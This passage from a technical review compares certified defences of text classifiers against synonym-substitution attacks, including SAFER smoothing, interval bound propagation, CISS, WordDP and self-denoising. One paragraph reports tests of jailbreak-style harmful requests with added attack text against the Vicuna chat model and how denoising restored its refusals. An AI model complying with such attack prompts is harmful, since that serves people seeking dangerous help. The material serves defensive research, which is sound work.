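1. Let the cloud of X be the set of all altered copies that X can produce. If it contains N texts, each has probability 1/N. The cloud of X′ also contains N equally likely texts, because each replaced word has a perturbation set of the same size as the original word's.
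2. A text from the cloud of X is also in the cloud of X′ if each of its words belongs to both perturbation sets for that position. Where the attacker has changed nothing, this is always true. Where the attacker has replaced x, it is true for at least a share q_x of the words. The share of texts in both clouds is therefore at least the product of the overlaps at the changed positions. This product is smallest when the attacker changes the R words with the smallest overlaps, so the clouds always share at least 1 − q_X of their texts.
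3. Let A be the number of shared texts that f assigns to category c. Let B be the number of texts assigned to c that are only in the cloud of X, and B′ the number that are only in the cloud of X′. Then g(X, c) = (A + B)/N and g(X′, c) = (A + B′)/N.
4. Subtracting one share from the other cancels A and leaves (B′ − B)/N. Each cloud has at most q_X N texts that the other lacks, so B and B′ both lie between 0 and q_X N. The difference between the vote shares therefore lies between −q_X and q_X.

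The proof uses only the fact that f gives the same output for a text whichever cloud the text came from, which is true of every function of the text. Lee and colleagues introduce their method with the same argument, using uniform noise on continuous inputs. In that case the two clouds are overlapping cubes, and only the parts outside the overlap can change the vote.

### From the bound to a certificate

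An attack can lower the correct category's share by at most q_X and raise a rival's share by at most q_X. The smoothed classifier is therefore certified at X if

g(X, y) − g(X, y_B) > 2q_X,

where y is the correct category and y_B is the rival with the most votes. With two categories, the shares add up to 1, so the test becomes g(X, y) > 0.5 + q_X. Everything in it concerns the original text, so the certifier never has to search through the attacker's options.

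The certifier can't usually compute the vote shares exactly. Five words with 100 replacements each already give a cloud of 10¹⁰ texts. Ye and colleagues instead draw n altered copies, count the votes and allow for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from its true value. The measured margin must exceed

2q_X + 2√(ln(m/δ) / 2n),

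where m is the number of categories and δ is the accepted probability of error. If the true margin is too small for a certificate, this test wrongly issues one with probability at most δ. Neither the size of the cloud nor the length of the text appears in the sampling term.

Ye and colleagues use 5,000 copies and accept an error probability of 1%. For two categories, this adds 0.046 to the required margin. Halving that figure would take 20,000 copies.

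Suppose an attacker can replace five words in a review, each with an overlap of 0.98. If perturbation sets contain 100 words, each of the five shares 98 replacements with its worst synonym. The product of the overlaps is 0.98⁵ = 0.904, so q_X = 0.096. The required margin is 2 × 0.096 + 0.046 = 0.238, so the correct category needs about 62% of the votes, or 3,096 out of 5,000.

The requirement rises quickly with the number of words that the attacker may change:

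| Changed words, each with overlap 0.98 | q_X | Votes needed for the correct category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 54.3% |
| 5 | 0.096 | 61.9% |
| 10 | 0.183 | 70.6% |
| 20 | 0.332 | 85.5% |
| 30 | 0.455 | 97.8% |
| 35 | 0.507 | No certificate possible |

With 35 words, the clouds may share less than half of their texts. Then even a unanimous vote on the original proves nothing about the altered text, however many copies the certifier draws. With 5,000 copies, the allowance for sampling error lowers the limit to 33 words.

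A sharper statistical test would help a little. Hoeffding's inequality uses the same margin of error whether the vote is close or unanimous, although a unanimous vote is much stronger evidence. Cohen and colleagues use an exact test for votes between two outcomes. If all n copies agree, this test gives a lower bound of δ^(1/n) on the true share. For 5,000 unanimous votes and an error of δ = 1%, the bound is 99.9%, compared with 97.7% from Hoeffding's inequality. In the example, the exact test would raise the largest certificate from 32 changed words to 34.

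### Why the architecture and tokeniser don't matter

The value of q_X depends only on the text, the synonym sets, the perturbation sets and R. With the same sets and R, a review has the same q_X for a CNN, a character-level CNN and BERT. Only the vote depends on the model, and measuring it requires just the model's outputs.

In interval bound propagation (IBP), by contrast, every layer adds a calculation that can widen the intervals. A smoothing certificate has no such calculation, so it requires the same margin for a 24-layer network as for a single-layer one, and the certifier doesn't need to know which operations either network uses. Ye and colleagues could therefore apply one proof to all three kinds of model, and it certified most IMDB reviews with BERT.

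The architecture still affects how often certification succeeds. A model that classifies randomly altered texts well will have larger vote margins, so more of its predictions will be certified at the same value of q_X.

The proof covers subword models because SAFER replaces words in the text before the tokeniser runs. The function f takes a string of words and returns a category, so it includes both the tokeniser and the network. In the earlier example, "John Johanson's film is not good", changing "Johanson" to "Johnson" shifts the later tokens in BERT's input, but this shift happens inside f.

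For SAFER, suppose both surnames have the perturbation set {Johanson, Johnson} and the attacker can change nothing else. The two versions of the sentence then have the same cloud of texts, so they get the same vote shares. BERT may split these texts into different numbers of tokens, but that affects only its answer on each text, not which texts are in the cloud.

The bound also holds when a character-level model limits input length, because the cut-off is part of f and the bound applies to any f. The certifier needs a fixed way of dividing the text into words, since each perturbation set is defined for a word, but the model can divide the text differently.

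The base classifier can also be a large language model that wasn't trained for classification. *CluCERT* (2025) uses the same kind of vote, taking the model's most common answer across copies of the input in which words are randomly replaced with others of similar meaning.

### How every word can change at once

Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word in an IMDB review, which may be hundreds of words long. The table above seems to rule out certifying reviews this long, because the product of the overlaps must exceed one half and an overlap of 0.98 is already high. If each word and its synonym shared only 90 of their 100 replacements, changing seven words would bring the product below one half.

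This is possible because many words have an overlap of exactly 1, and multiplying by 1 doesn't lower the product. Ye and colleagues call two words connected if a chain of synonyms leads from one to the other, so each word belongs to one connected group. If the group has fewer than K words (100 by default), every member gets the whole group as its perturbation set. A word and its synonym then have the same replacements, so their overlap is 1. An attacker could swap 200 such words for synonyms without changing the review's cloud. If the review had no other replaceable words, q_X would be 0, and any majority large enough to rule out sampling error would be enough for a certificate.

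But identical perturbation sets also remove information. If two texts differ only in words from the same small group, the smoothed classifier gives them the same label, even if the base classifier does not. As with shared embeddings, this becomes a problem when a long chain of synonyms links words with opposite meanings.

Jia and colleagues found a group of 19,122 connected words that contains both "good" and "bad". If SAFER used such a large group as a perturbation set, it would replace either word with a random choice from the whole group. The smoothed classifier would then have to classify a review without most of the words that express an opinion.

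SAFER therefore limits each perturbation set P(x) to K words. If a group has K words or more, P(x) contains only the K words closest to x in embedding space. Neighbouring words get similar but not identical sets, so their overlap is usually below 1. Words further apart can have completely different sets, because if each step along a chain of synonyms replaces two of a set's 100 words, 50 steps can replace them all. The vote can differ between "good" and "bad" even though each single substitution changes it only a little.

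Grouping also makes synonyms' perturbation sets equal in size, as the theorem requires. Synonyms always belong to the same group, so their perturbation sets each contain K words if the group has at least K, and the whole group otherwise.

Increasing K, the size of the replacement sets, makes the sets of neighbouring words overlap more, but it also makes the replacements less accurate and the altered copies less like the original. Of the five values that Ye and colleagues tried, from 20 to 1,000, K = 100 gave the highest certified accuracy.

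*Robust Encodings* (2020) describes a similar compromise in a defence against typos that maps each word and its misspellings to a common code. If all words shared one code, typos could not change the classifier's output, but the classifier could not tell words apart. If every word had its own code, a typo of "aunt" could get a different code from "aunt" itself.

With two categories and 5,000 copies, SAFER can certify a review only if q_X is below 0.477. In every IMDB review that Ye and colleagues certified, the clouds must therefore share more than 52% of their texts even after the worst permitted change to every word. In a long certified review, most of the replaceable words must have overlaps of 1 or very close to 1.

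*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a related method, WordDP, which limits the ratio by which an attack can change vote scores instead of the difference. If an attack can change each category's expected score by a factor of at most e^ε, the answer is certified when the highest score is more than e^(2ε) times the second highest. For ε = 0.2 and two categories, the highest score must be more than about 60% of the total.

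WordDP assumes that all the words in a synonym set share that same synonym set. This rules out chains such as the one from "good" to "bad", where neighbouring words have different synonym sets. If a synonym table had this property, SAFER could use the synonym sets as perturbation sets, and every overlap would be 1.

Wang and colleagues also criticise SAFER because computing the intersections of the word sets slows its predictions. But each word's overlap q_x depends only on the word and the lists, so a certifier can compute it once for the whole vocabulary. Finding q_X for a new text then takes only a lookup for each word, a sort and a multiplication.

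### Why only more knowledge can improve the bound

Ye and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight. For any vote on X, they construct another base classifier that gives the top two categories the same shares, but whose shares change by the full amount the bound allows under the worst permitted substitution. The change is smaller only where a share would otherwise fall below 0 or rise above 1. A certifier who knows only the shares on X cannot tell which of the two classifiers they have, so they must allow for the worse one.

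Suppose q_X = 0.1 and the vote on a review is 58% positive and 42% negative. Let X* be the worst permitted version of the review. The two clouds share 90% of their texts. A base classifier could answer as follows:

| Texts | Positive, as a share of one cloud | Negative, as a share of one cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the cloud of X | 10% | 0% |
| In both clouds | 48% | 42% |
| Only in the cloud of X* | 0% | 10% |

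On X, the first two rows give 58% positive and 42% negative, as observed. On X*, the last two rows give 48% positive and 52% negative, so the attack succeeds. No valid method could certify the review from the 58% alone. At 61%, the same construction would leave 51% positive on X*, and the certificate would hold.

A real network is unlikely to divide its answers this neatly between the two clouds, so the smoothed classifier is often more robust than its certificate shows. Lee and colleagues measured this gap on images of handwritten digits in which each pixel was either black or white, so they could check every change of one or two pixels. With one pixel changed, their certificates covered 92.1% of the images, while the exhaustive check gave an exact figure of 95.4%. With two pixels changed, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%. They attribute the gap to the requirement that the certificate hold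 for every possible base classifier.

They also showed that knowing the structure of the base classifier can make the guarantee exact. For decision trees that use each input feature at most once, they computed the exact worst case instead of allowing for any possible classifier, so the resulting certificate no longer applies to every model. On a set of molecules, the exact guarantee for the predicted probability was on average 0.36 higher than the general one with one changed feature, and 0.40 higher with two.

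The extra knowledge can also come from further queries, which keeps the method black-box. In the example, the certifier could take a separate vote on the texts in both clouds. If 58% of those were positive too, then at least 0.9 × 58% ≈ 52% of the cloud of X* would be positive, and the attack with X* would fail. However, this covers only one altered text, and a certificate has to cover them all.

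Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed a general version of this idea for images in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*. They take a second vote with another kind of noise, usually one that stays closer to the original image, and look for the worst base classifier that fits both results. On all three image collections they tried, this gave larger certified distances than a single vote. They also proved that, with two categories, one additional vote can be enough to find the exact certified distance. For this to work, the second kind of noise would have to match the region where the base classifier gives a particular answer, which is difficult to find when the classifier is a neural network.

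*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proposes using the gradient of the vote share, which shows how fast the vote changes near the original input. According to Li and colleagues, this helps only slightly in practice and needs many samples.

The tightness theorem holds for given perturbation sets and doesn't rule out better ones, which would change both q_X and the smoothed classifier. Ye and colleagues call their choice of sets heuristic and say it may not be the best.

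### The certificate covers the vote, not the base classifier

Ye and colleagues state their test as a guarantee for f, the base classifier, but their proof establishes it only for the smoothed classifier. In the example with five replaceable words, suppose each has eight synonyms. The attacker can then write 9⁵ = 59,049 versions of the review, counting the original. If each perturbation set has 100 words, these versions make up at most 0.0006% of the cloud. The base classifier could get all of them wrong and still give the correct category well over 62% of the votes.

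A certificate of this kind protects users only if the deployed system runs the base classifier on many randomly altered copies of each incoming text and returns the most common answer. A company that certifies its model with SAFER but then runs the base classifier once per text has no guarantee. The base classifier must also be accurate on altered texts, or the vote will be wrong or too close to certify, so Ye and colleagues train it on random substitutions.

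The deployed system also has to estimate the vote from a sample. The certificate guarantees that the correct category has the largest true share on every permitted text, but an attack may leave it with such a small lead that a sample of a few hundred copies could show the wrong winner. Cohen and colleagues' system therefore abstains when the sampled vote is too close to call. On unaltered ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

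An attacker may therefore be able to make the system abstain on a certified input, even though they cannot change the true winner. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a minimum lead instead of a bare majority. SAFER's bound allows this too, because an attack can reduce the lead by at most 2q_X. In the five-word example, guaranteeing a lead of 10 percentage points on every permitted text would raise the required share of votes from 62% to 67%.

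## How do the two kinds of certificate compare in accuracy, cost and strength of guarantee?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) and SAFER can both certify a word-level CNN against synonym swaps, so they can be compared directly. In the paper that introduced SAFER, Ye and colleagues reported that it certified slightly more film reviews than IBP on the same kind of CNN, and clearly more with BERT. Later experiments with a different synonym table were less favourable to SAFER.

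### SAFER and IBP on the same reviews

Ye and colleagues used 1,250 IMDB film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and 6,500 Amazon product reviews with five possible labels, all drawn at random from the test sets. The attacker could replace every word at once, using any synonym whose embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to that of the original word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. SAFER drew 5,000 altered copies of each review and certified at 99% confidence. The IBP networks followed the training schedules recommended by Jia and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

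| Method | Model | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Huang and colleagues' version | CNN | 78.74 | 12.36 |
| IBP, Jia and colleagues' version | CNN | 79.74 | 14.00 |
| SAFER | CNN | 81.16 | 24.92 |
| SAFER | Character-level CNN | 82.03 | – |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35 | – |

SAFER's best IMDB result, with BERT, is 7.6 points above IBP's best, with a CNN. On the CNN, SAFER is only 1.4 points ahead of IBP. The other 6.2 points, about four-fifths of the advantage, come from SAFER being able to use BERT, the better model.

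The 1.4-point difference is about 18 of the 1,250 reviews. Scores on a sample this size typically vary by about one point by chance, so the difference is weak evidence that SAFER is the better method for a CNN. The gain from BERT is about 77 reviews, too many to attribute to chance.

On Amazon, SAFER leads by almost 11 points, but all the scores are very low. With five labels, the most common one makes up at least 20% of the reviews. A classifier that always predicted this label would have a certified accuracy of at least 20%, since no substitution could change its prediction. Both IBP networks scored below this baseline, and SAFER beat it by at most five points.

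### How much randomness to use

SAFER's main setting is K, the largest number of words allowed in a perturbation set. Ye and colleagues varied it for the CNN on IMDB:

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 2.41 |

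With K = 20, about a quarter of the correct answers get no certificate. Raising K to 1,000 gives almost every correct answer a certificate, but the classifier then gets a third of the reviews wrong.

SAFER's small lead over IBP on the CNN depends on the value of K. At K = 50, SAFER's certified accuracy is 2.4 points lower than that of the better IBP network, and at K = 250 the two are almost equal.

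Clean accuracy may be a better reason to prefer SAFER. At K = 100, the smoothed CNN classifies 88% of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 81% for Jia and colleagues' IBP-trained CNN. The comparison is rough because the synonym sets differ, and Ye and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for their own IBP networks.

A defence can use more randomness when the attacker can change only part of the text. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, replacing half of the words at random reduced accuracy to 4%. When the attacker could change only a passage added to the end of the text, the defence could randomise that passage alone, and accuracy was still 89% at the same replacement rate. SAFER's attacker can change words anywhere, so the defender has to randomise the whole review.

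### Smoothing inside the network

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* presents a method called CISS that combines IBP with smoothing. It adds the noise to a vector inside the network instead of replacing words in the text:

1. A shallow CNN, the encoder, turns the text X into a vector s. IBP computes limits ℓᵢ and uᵢ for each entry sᵢ over all permitted substitutions. No substitution can then move the vector further than D = √(Σ max(uᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − ℓᵢ)²).
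2. The certifier makes many copies of s and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. A second small CNN converts the noisy vectors into a form that BERT can take as input, and BERT classifies them.
3. If the winning category has a share p of the votes, the guarantee for noisy images applies, so no shift of less than σ Φ⁻¹(p) can change the winner. The text gets a certificate if this distance is at least D.

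For example, if σ = 1 and substitutions can move the vector by up to 2, the winner needs about 97.7% of the votes.

The certifier needs the encoder's weights but only BERT's outputs. IBP has to bound only the shallow encoder, not BERT's 12 layers. However, the defender has to train the encoder and BERT together, with a penalty whenever D is too close to the certified distance. The amount of noise has little effect, because the encoder can adjust the scale of its vectors to match. On Yelp, certified accuracy stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as σ rose from 0.5 to 4.

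The CISS paper compares the three methods on Yelp and IMDB by certified accuracy and by accuracy under an attack called ASCC. ASCC searches for the most harmful mixture of synonym embeddings and converts it back into words.

| Method and model | Yelp, certified | Yelp, attacked | IMDB, certified | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | – | 50.09 | – | 5.68 |
| IBP, CNN | 83.81 | 84.45 | 68.60 | 74.80 |
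| IBP, BERT | not available | – | not available | – |
| SAFER, BERT | 80.63 | 80.63 | 69.20 | 69.20 |
| CISS, BERT | 90.58 | 91.72 | 76.45 | 78.29 |

"Not available" means that the IBP bounds for BERT were too loose to use.

SAFER's certified accuracy equals its accuracy under attack on each of the two datasets. If these were separate measurements, the attack would have had to succeed on every review that SAFER classified correctly but couldn't certify. That is unlikely to happen twice, so one set of scores probably repeats the other. If the certified scores were repeated as the attack scores, SAFER's accuracy under attack could be higher than the table shows.

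Another table in the paper, which gives CISS a score of 83.1% on Yelp, is labelled "certified accuracy". But the attacks tested there also paraphrase sentences and add or delete words, which the certificate does not cover. The paper's introduction correctly describes the same 83.1% as empirical robustness.

### Why SAFER's score fell from 87% to 69%

SAFER's certified accuracy for BERT on IMDB was 87.35% in Ye and colleagues' experiments and 69.20% in the CISS experiments, but the two figures are for different attackers. The CISS experiments used Jia and colleagues' substitution table, which allows up to eight neighbours per word, without the language-model filter that Jia and colleagues applied when testing. SAFER's score was 18 points lower in the CISS experiments, and IBP's score for a CNN was 11 points lower.

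SAFER probably loses more because it draws its replacements from groups of connected words, and the largest group in Jia and colleagues' table has over 19,000 words, many of them unrelated. The CISS paper gives a similar explanation and reports that clean accuracy had to fall from 96% to 82% before SAFER gained some robustness.

The CISS experiments also required 99.9% confidence instead of 99%, but this explains little of the drop. With 5,000 copies and two categories, the higher confidence level raises SAFER's allowance for sampling error only from 4.6 to 5.5 percentage points.

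With this table, IBP on a shallow CNN certified three percentage points more of the Yelp reviews than SAFER on BERT. The harm from the noise SAFER needs can therefore outweigh the benefit of a stronger model.

### Which scores are comparable

*Text-CRS* (2023) also compares SAFER and CISS, using 500 texts from each dataset, 100,000 samples per text and 99.9% confidence. It introduces a smoothing method that draws close synonyms more often than distant ones. The next table lists the IMDB certified accuracies from all four papers. The ranges for *Text-CRS* cover three noise levels.

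| | Jia and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | CISS paper | *Text-CRS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted replacements | Up to 8 neighbours, filtered by a language model | Similarity of at least 0.8 | Up to 8 neighbours, unfiltered | Lists of 50, 100 or 250 similar words |
| IBP, CNN | 74.2 | 79.7 | 68.6 | – |
| SAFER, CNN | – | 81.2 | – | – |
| SAFER, BERT | – | 87.4 | 69.2 | 75.8–86.4 |
| CISS, BERT | – | – | 76.5 | 82.4–84.8 |
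| *Text-CRS*, BERT | – | – | – | 78.8–89.6 |

Only scores in the same column are directly comparable, because different columns cover different attackers. SAFER's 81.2% on a CNN is 7 points above the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues originally reported for IBP, but Ye and colleagues measured a lead only a fifth as large when they used the same synonyms for both methods. The original IBP figure also comes from a different sample, of 1,000 reviews.

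The ranking of CISS and SAFER changes too. CISS was seven points ahead in its own paper, but in *Text-CRS*, SAFER's best score is 1.6 points higher than CISS's. That difference is eight reviews, too few to show that SAFER is better. At the highest noise level, CISS leads by eight points.

*Text-CRS* reports certified accuracies of 83.8% for SAFER and 25.6% for CISS on 500 reviews altered by TextFooler that had fooled an ordinary BERT. TextFooler may have used substitutions that CISS had not been trained to withstand. But the CISS paper reports 78.29% under its own attack, so it is also possible that the retrained CISS model was not working properly.

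The *Text-CRS* method's own certificate cannot cover every word in a long review. It counts replacing a word with its closest synonym as one step, with its second closest as two, and so on. At the lowest noise level, even 100,000 unanimous votes certify only about 89 steps. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so changing every word to its closest synonym would take 215 steps. The method's best score, 89.6%, comes from this noise level. The paper's definition of certified accuracy sets no minimum number of steps, and its plots show certified accuracy falling as more steps are required. The 89.6% is therefore a weaker result than Ye and colleagues' 87.35%, which allows every word to change.

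Scores on datasets with the same name are also not always comparable. On Amazon, SAFER scores between 80% and 90% in *Text-CRS*, which uses two labels (positive and negative), and 24.92% in Ye and colleagues' experiments, which use five.

### WordDP and differential privacy

Wang and colleagues based WordDP on differential privacy, a way to publish results from a database without revealing much about any single record. It adds enough randomness to the computation that changing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. WordDP treats a text as the database and its words as the records, so substituting a word can change the classifier's expected scores only by a limited amount.

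WordDP does this with the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy. Let f(X) be the list of scores that the classifier gives to text X. The mechanism draws an altered text X′ with probability proportional to

exp(ε u(X′) / 2Δ), where u(X′) = exp(−‖f(X′) − f(X)‖₁).

The utility u is close to 1 when X′ gets nearly the same scores as X, so the mechanism is more likely to select such texts. Wang and colleagues take u to lie between 1/e and 1, so its range Δ is about 0.63.

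Drawing from this distribution exactly would require running the classifier on every permitted text. Wang and colleagues instead draw texts uniformly at random and weight each one by exp(ε u(X′) / 2Δ) in the average. The weights can differ by at most a factor of e^(ε/2), which is only 1.11 for ε = 0.2, so the result is close to the unweighted average that SAFER would use.

A smaller ε makes certification easier in WordDP. When ε is 1.5, the highest score must be about 20 times the second highest, and WordDP certifies almost nothing. As ε approaches 0, the highest score only has to be higher than the others, so almost any text would qualify.

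That is valid only if the original and the attacked text have the same set of possible altered copies. They do if every word may change and all synonyms share one synonym set. But WordDP usually limits the number of changed words to some L, such as 20 or 40. A copy that differs from the attacked text in L words can differ from the original in up to 2L, so it may not be a possible copy of the original. No factor e^ε can then limit the change in that copy's probability. Wang and colleagues' proof uses the same set for both texts and doesn't cover this case.

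Their experiments also give some reason for doubt, because they compare different measures of accuracy. The experiments used PWWS, which substitutes synonyms from WordNet, to attack a single-layer LSTM. On IMDB, WordDP scored 97.2%, SAFER 72.7% and IBP 72.2%. WordDP's score is its conditional accuracy, the share of certified texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so it leaves out every text that WordDP could not certify. The other two scores are ordinary accuracies on attacked texts, and none of the three is certified accuracy.

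Wang and colleagues report that WordDP classified close to 100% of unaltered texts correctly, so if the certificates held, conditional accuracy should also have been close to 100%. On AG News it was at most 71.9%, so over a quarter of the certified texts were misclassified after the attack. PWWS may have used words outside WordDP's synonym sets, or the certificates themselves may be invalid.

### What each certificate costs

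Certifying a network is fast once it has been through IBP training. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5 seconds. The genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews, more than 2,000 times as long, and it cannot prove that a prediction is robust.

SAFER needs 5,000 runs of the model for each certificate, so certifying Ye and colleagues' IMDB sample takes 6.25 million runs. The time depends on the model. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs per image, which took 15 seconds with a network for small images and 110 seconds with one for ImageNet photographs.

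The CISS paper reports about 12 hours on one graphics processor for 25,000 IMDB reviews, with 30,000 samples per review. BERT would have to process about 17,000 inputs per second, almost 20 times the rate of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network. That is implausibly fast for BERT, so the 12 hours may be for fewer reviews.

Wang and colleagues measured 230 seconds per IMDB review for SAFER and 6.25 seconds for WordDP. On AG News the times were 97 and 3.2 seconds. They attribute the gap to SAFER's set intersections, which a certifier needs to compute only once. They don't say how many samples each method drew, but if SAFER drew its usual 5,000 per review, it took 46 milliseconds per sample on IMDB, which is slow for a single-layer LSTM. The difference may therefore reflect the implementation more than the method.

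IBP takes longer to train than SAFER. Jia and colleagues found that an epoch, one pass through the training data, took two to four times as long with IBP as with normal training. Ye and colleagues trained their IBP models for 60 epochs on IMDB and 100 on Amazon, compared with 10 and 20 for SAFER. SAFER's epochs should take about as long as normal ones, because each text needs only one randomly altered copy. IBP training would therefore take roughly 12 to 24 times as long as SAFER training on IMDB and 10 to 20 times as long on Amazon.

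SAFER soon uses up this saving. Ten epochs on about 25,000 training reviews come to 250,000 runs of the model, as many as SAFER needs to certify 50 reviews. (A training run costs more, because it also has to compute gradients.)

The difference in computation continues after deployment. An IBP-trained network answers with a single run and needs only a little more calculation for a certificate. A smoothed classifier answers by taking a vote over many copies of the text, so with 100 copies, each answer takes 100 times as much computation as one run of the base model.

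### Certainty and confidence

An IBP certificate is deterministic. If the program is correct and rounding errors don't matter, no permitted text can change the network's answer. SAFER's bound on how far an attack can shift the vote is just as certain, but the certifier only estimates the vote from a sample. An unlucky sample can make the winner's lead look large enough for a certificate when it isn't.

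The 1% error rate means that if a text does not qualify for a certificate, SAFER issues one at most 1% of the time. The share of issued certificates that are wrong can be higher than 1%, because it also depends on how many texts fail to qualify.

In the IMDB experiment with BERT, SAFER certified about 1,092 reviews and rejected 158. If about 160 reviews did not qualify, and each had at most a 1% chance of being certified anyway, one would expect at most 1.6 false certificates, or about 0.15% of those issued. In the Amazon experiment, SAFER certified about 1,620 reviews and rejected 4,880, so the same calculation gives at most 49 expected false certificates, or 3% of those issued. Most unqualified texts fall well short of the required lead, so their chance of a false certificate is much lower than 1%.

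SAFER's certified accuracy is strictly an estimate, while IBP's is an exact count of the test texts that it can prove robust. Cohen and colleagues call theirs "approximate certified test set accuracy" for this reason. With an error rate of 0.1%, they found a negligible difference between this figure and a properly corrected one.

To be 99% sure that a batch of 1,250 reviews contains no false certificates, it is enough to divide the 1% error rate by 1,250, giving 0.0008% per review. With 5,000 copies per review and two categories, this raises SAFER's allowance for sampling error from 4.6 to 7.1 percentage points. Drawing about 11,700 copies instead would keep the allowance at 4.6 points. Extra confidence takes fairly little extra computation because the number of copies needed grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls. Complete certainty would require the base classifier's answer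 on every possible altered copy.

The CISS paper tested a much looser standard, using 300 samples instead of 30,000 and 95% confidence instead of 99.9%. Certified accuracy on IMDB fell only from 76.45% to 75.25%, but the maximum chance of certifying a review that doesn't qualify rose from 0.1% to 5%, so the second score has a weaker guarantee.

The stated error rate also assumes one attempt per text. If a certifier draws new samples every time a text fails certification and stops at the first success, the chance of a false certificate rises with each attempt. At a 1% error rate per attempt, it could be as high as 63% after 100 attempts.

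People who test certificates by attacking them can make a similar mistake. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes a failed attempt to reproduce a reported attack that uses rounding errors to break smoothing certificates. The paper notes that a wrong majority in one sample doesn't show that the smoothed classifier's true answer has changed. Someone who tries enough altered inputs will eventually find one where the sampled vote is wrong by chance. An attack refutes a certificate only if the wrong answer leads by more than sampling error could explain, after allowing for the number of inputs tried.

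## Can a model be certified without retraining it?

SAFER's proof works with any classifier, but the accuracies Ye and colleagues report depend on noise training, in which the classifier is trained on randomly altered texts. They say standard training is possible but noise training improves the result. They don't show how much SAFER could certify on an existing model that can't be retrained.

Salman and colleagues measured how much training on noisy images matters. After smoothing, an ordinary 50-layer network classified only 12% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and 4% both correctly and with a certificate for changes of up to 0.5. For the same kind of network trained on noisy images, these figures were 70% and 52%.

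In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repair the altered copies of the input text instead of retraining the model. They do so because outsiders can't train a language model whose weights are private, and even the owner may find training too expensive.

### A denoiser in front of the model

Salman and colleagues' method, denoised smoothing, puts a second network, the denoiser, in front of the classifier to remove the random noise from each copy before the classifier labels it. The certificate remains valid because smoothing works for any function of the noisy image, and the denoiser and classifier together are such a function. The denoiser must take only the noisy copy as input. If it also used the original image, an attacker who changed the original could influence the denoising in a way the proof doesn't cover.

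A denoiser can be trained to make its output resemble the clean image. Salman and colleagues got better certificates by training it so that the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The denoised images had strange artefacts, but the classifier labelled them more reliably. This training needs the classifier's gradients, so when those were unavailable, they used gradients from other classifiers.

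Denoisers trained with stand-ins worked almost as well as those trained with gradients from the real classifier. For changes of up to 0.5, certified accuracy was 31% with a stand-in and 33% with the real classifier, compared with 4% without a denoiser and 52% from noise training. For changes of up to 1.0, the denoisers reached 12% and 14%, compared with 39% from noise training.

They also tried the method on four commercial image services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models they could only query. To limit the cost, they used 100 photographs and 100 noisy copies of each. Denoising improved the certificates for all four services. As with SAFER, the guarantee covers only the vote over the noisy copies, not a service's answer to a single image.

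### Language models that repair their own input

A language model can serve as both denoiser and classifier. Self-denoised smoothing replaces randomly chosen words with placeholders, prompts the model to fill them in, and then prompts it to classify the completed text. It repeats this on many copies of the text and chooses the final label by vote. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, tested this on Alpaca, an open language model, without further training.

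The table gives accuracy in percent on unaltered texts and under two attacks that edit characters, DeepWordBug and TextBugger. No method in it fine-tunes Alpaca.

| Method | SST-2: unaltered / DeepWordBug / TextBugger | AG News: unaltered / DeepWordBug / TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 89.0 / 52.0 / 45.0 | 85.0 / 58.5 / 50.5 |
| SAFER | 85.0 / 57.0 / 54.0 | 83.0 / 55.5 / 53.0 |
| Placeholders only | 84.0 / 52.5 / 48.0 | 82.0 / 58.0 / 53.0 |
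| Self-denoising | 90.0 / 64.5 / 55.5 | 84.0 / 70.0 / 66.0 |

Without noise training, SAFER changed accuracy under attack by −3 to +9 points, placeholders alone changed it by −0.5 to +3, and self-denoising raised it by 10.5 to 15.5. Each accuracy under attack was measured on only 200 texts, so differences of a few points mean little. None of these figures is a certified accuracy.

Ji and colleagues also report higher certified accuracy than with placeholders alone. When the attacker could change 5% of the words, the gain was 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. These appear to be relative gains. They were measured on 100 texts per dataset, using 500 copies of each text.

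Those gains did not come from the language model's repairs. Ji and colleagues chose the best share of words to hide for each size of attack, and for attacks on 5% of the words it was 70% on SST-2 and 80% on AG News. With so few words left, the model's replacements could change the meaning of the text, so the method deletes the placeholders instead of filling them in. The results therefore suggest that Alpaca performs better on a shortened text than on one full of placeholders. Alpaca filled the gaps only for smaller attacks, up to 4% of the words on SST-2 and 2% on AG News.

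Repairing the text helped more visibly with Vicuna, a chat model, which Ji and colleagues tested on 50 harmful requests with attack text added. Vicuna was supposed to recognise each request as harmful and refuse it. When they randomly changed 30% of the characters, Vicuna answered 76% of one set of attacks by saying that it didn't understand. When they instead hid 30% of the words and had Vicuna fill them in, it never gave that answer, and it recognised and refused every request in that set. These tests used votes over ten copies and don't provide a certificate.

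Self-denoising is slow because, whenever the model fills gaps, each copy needs one call to repair the text and another to classify it. 500 copies therefore need 1,000 calls.

### How CluCERT tries to reduce the cost

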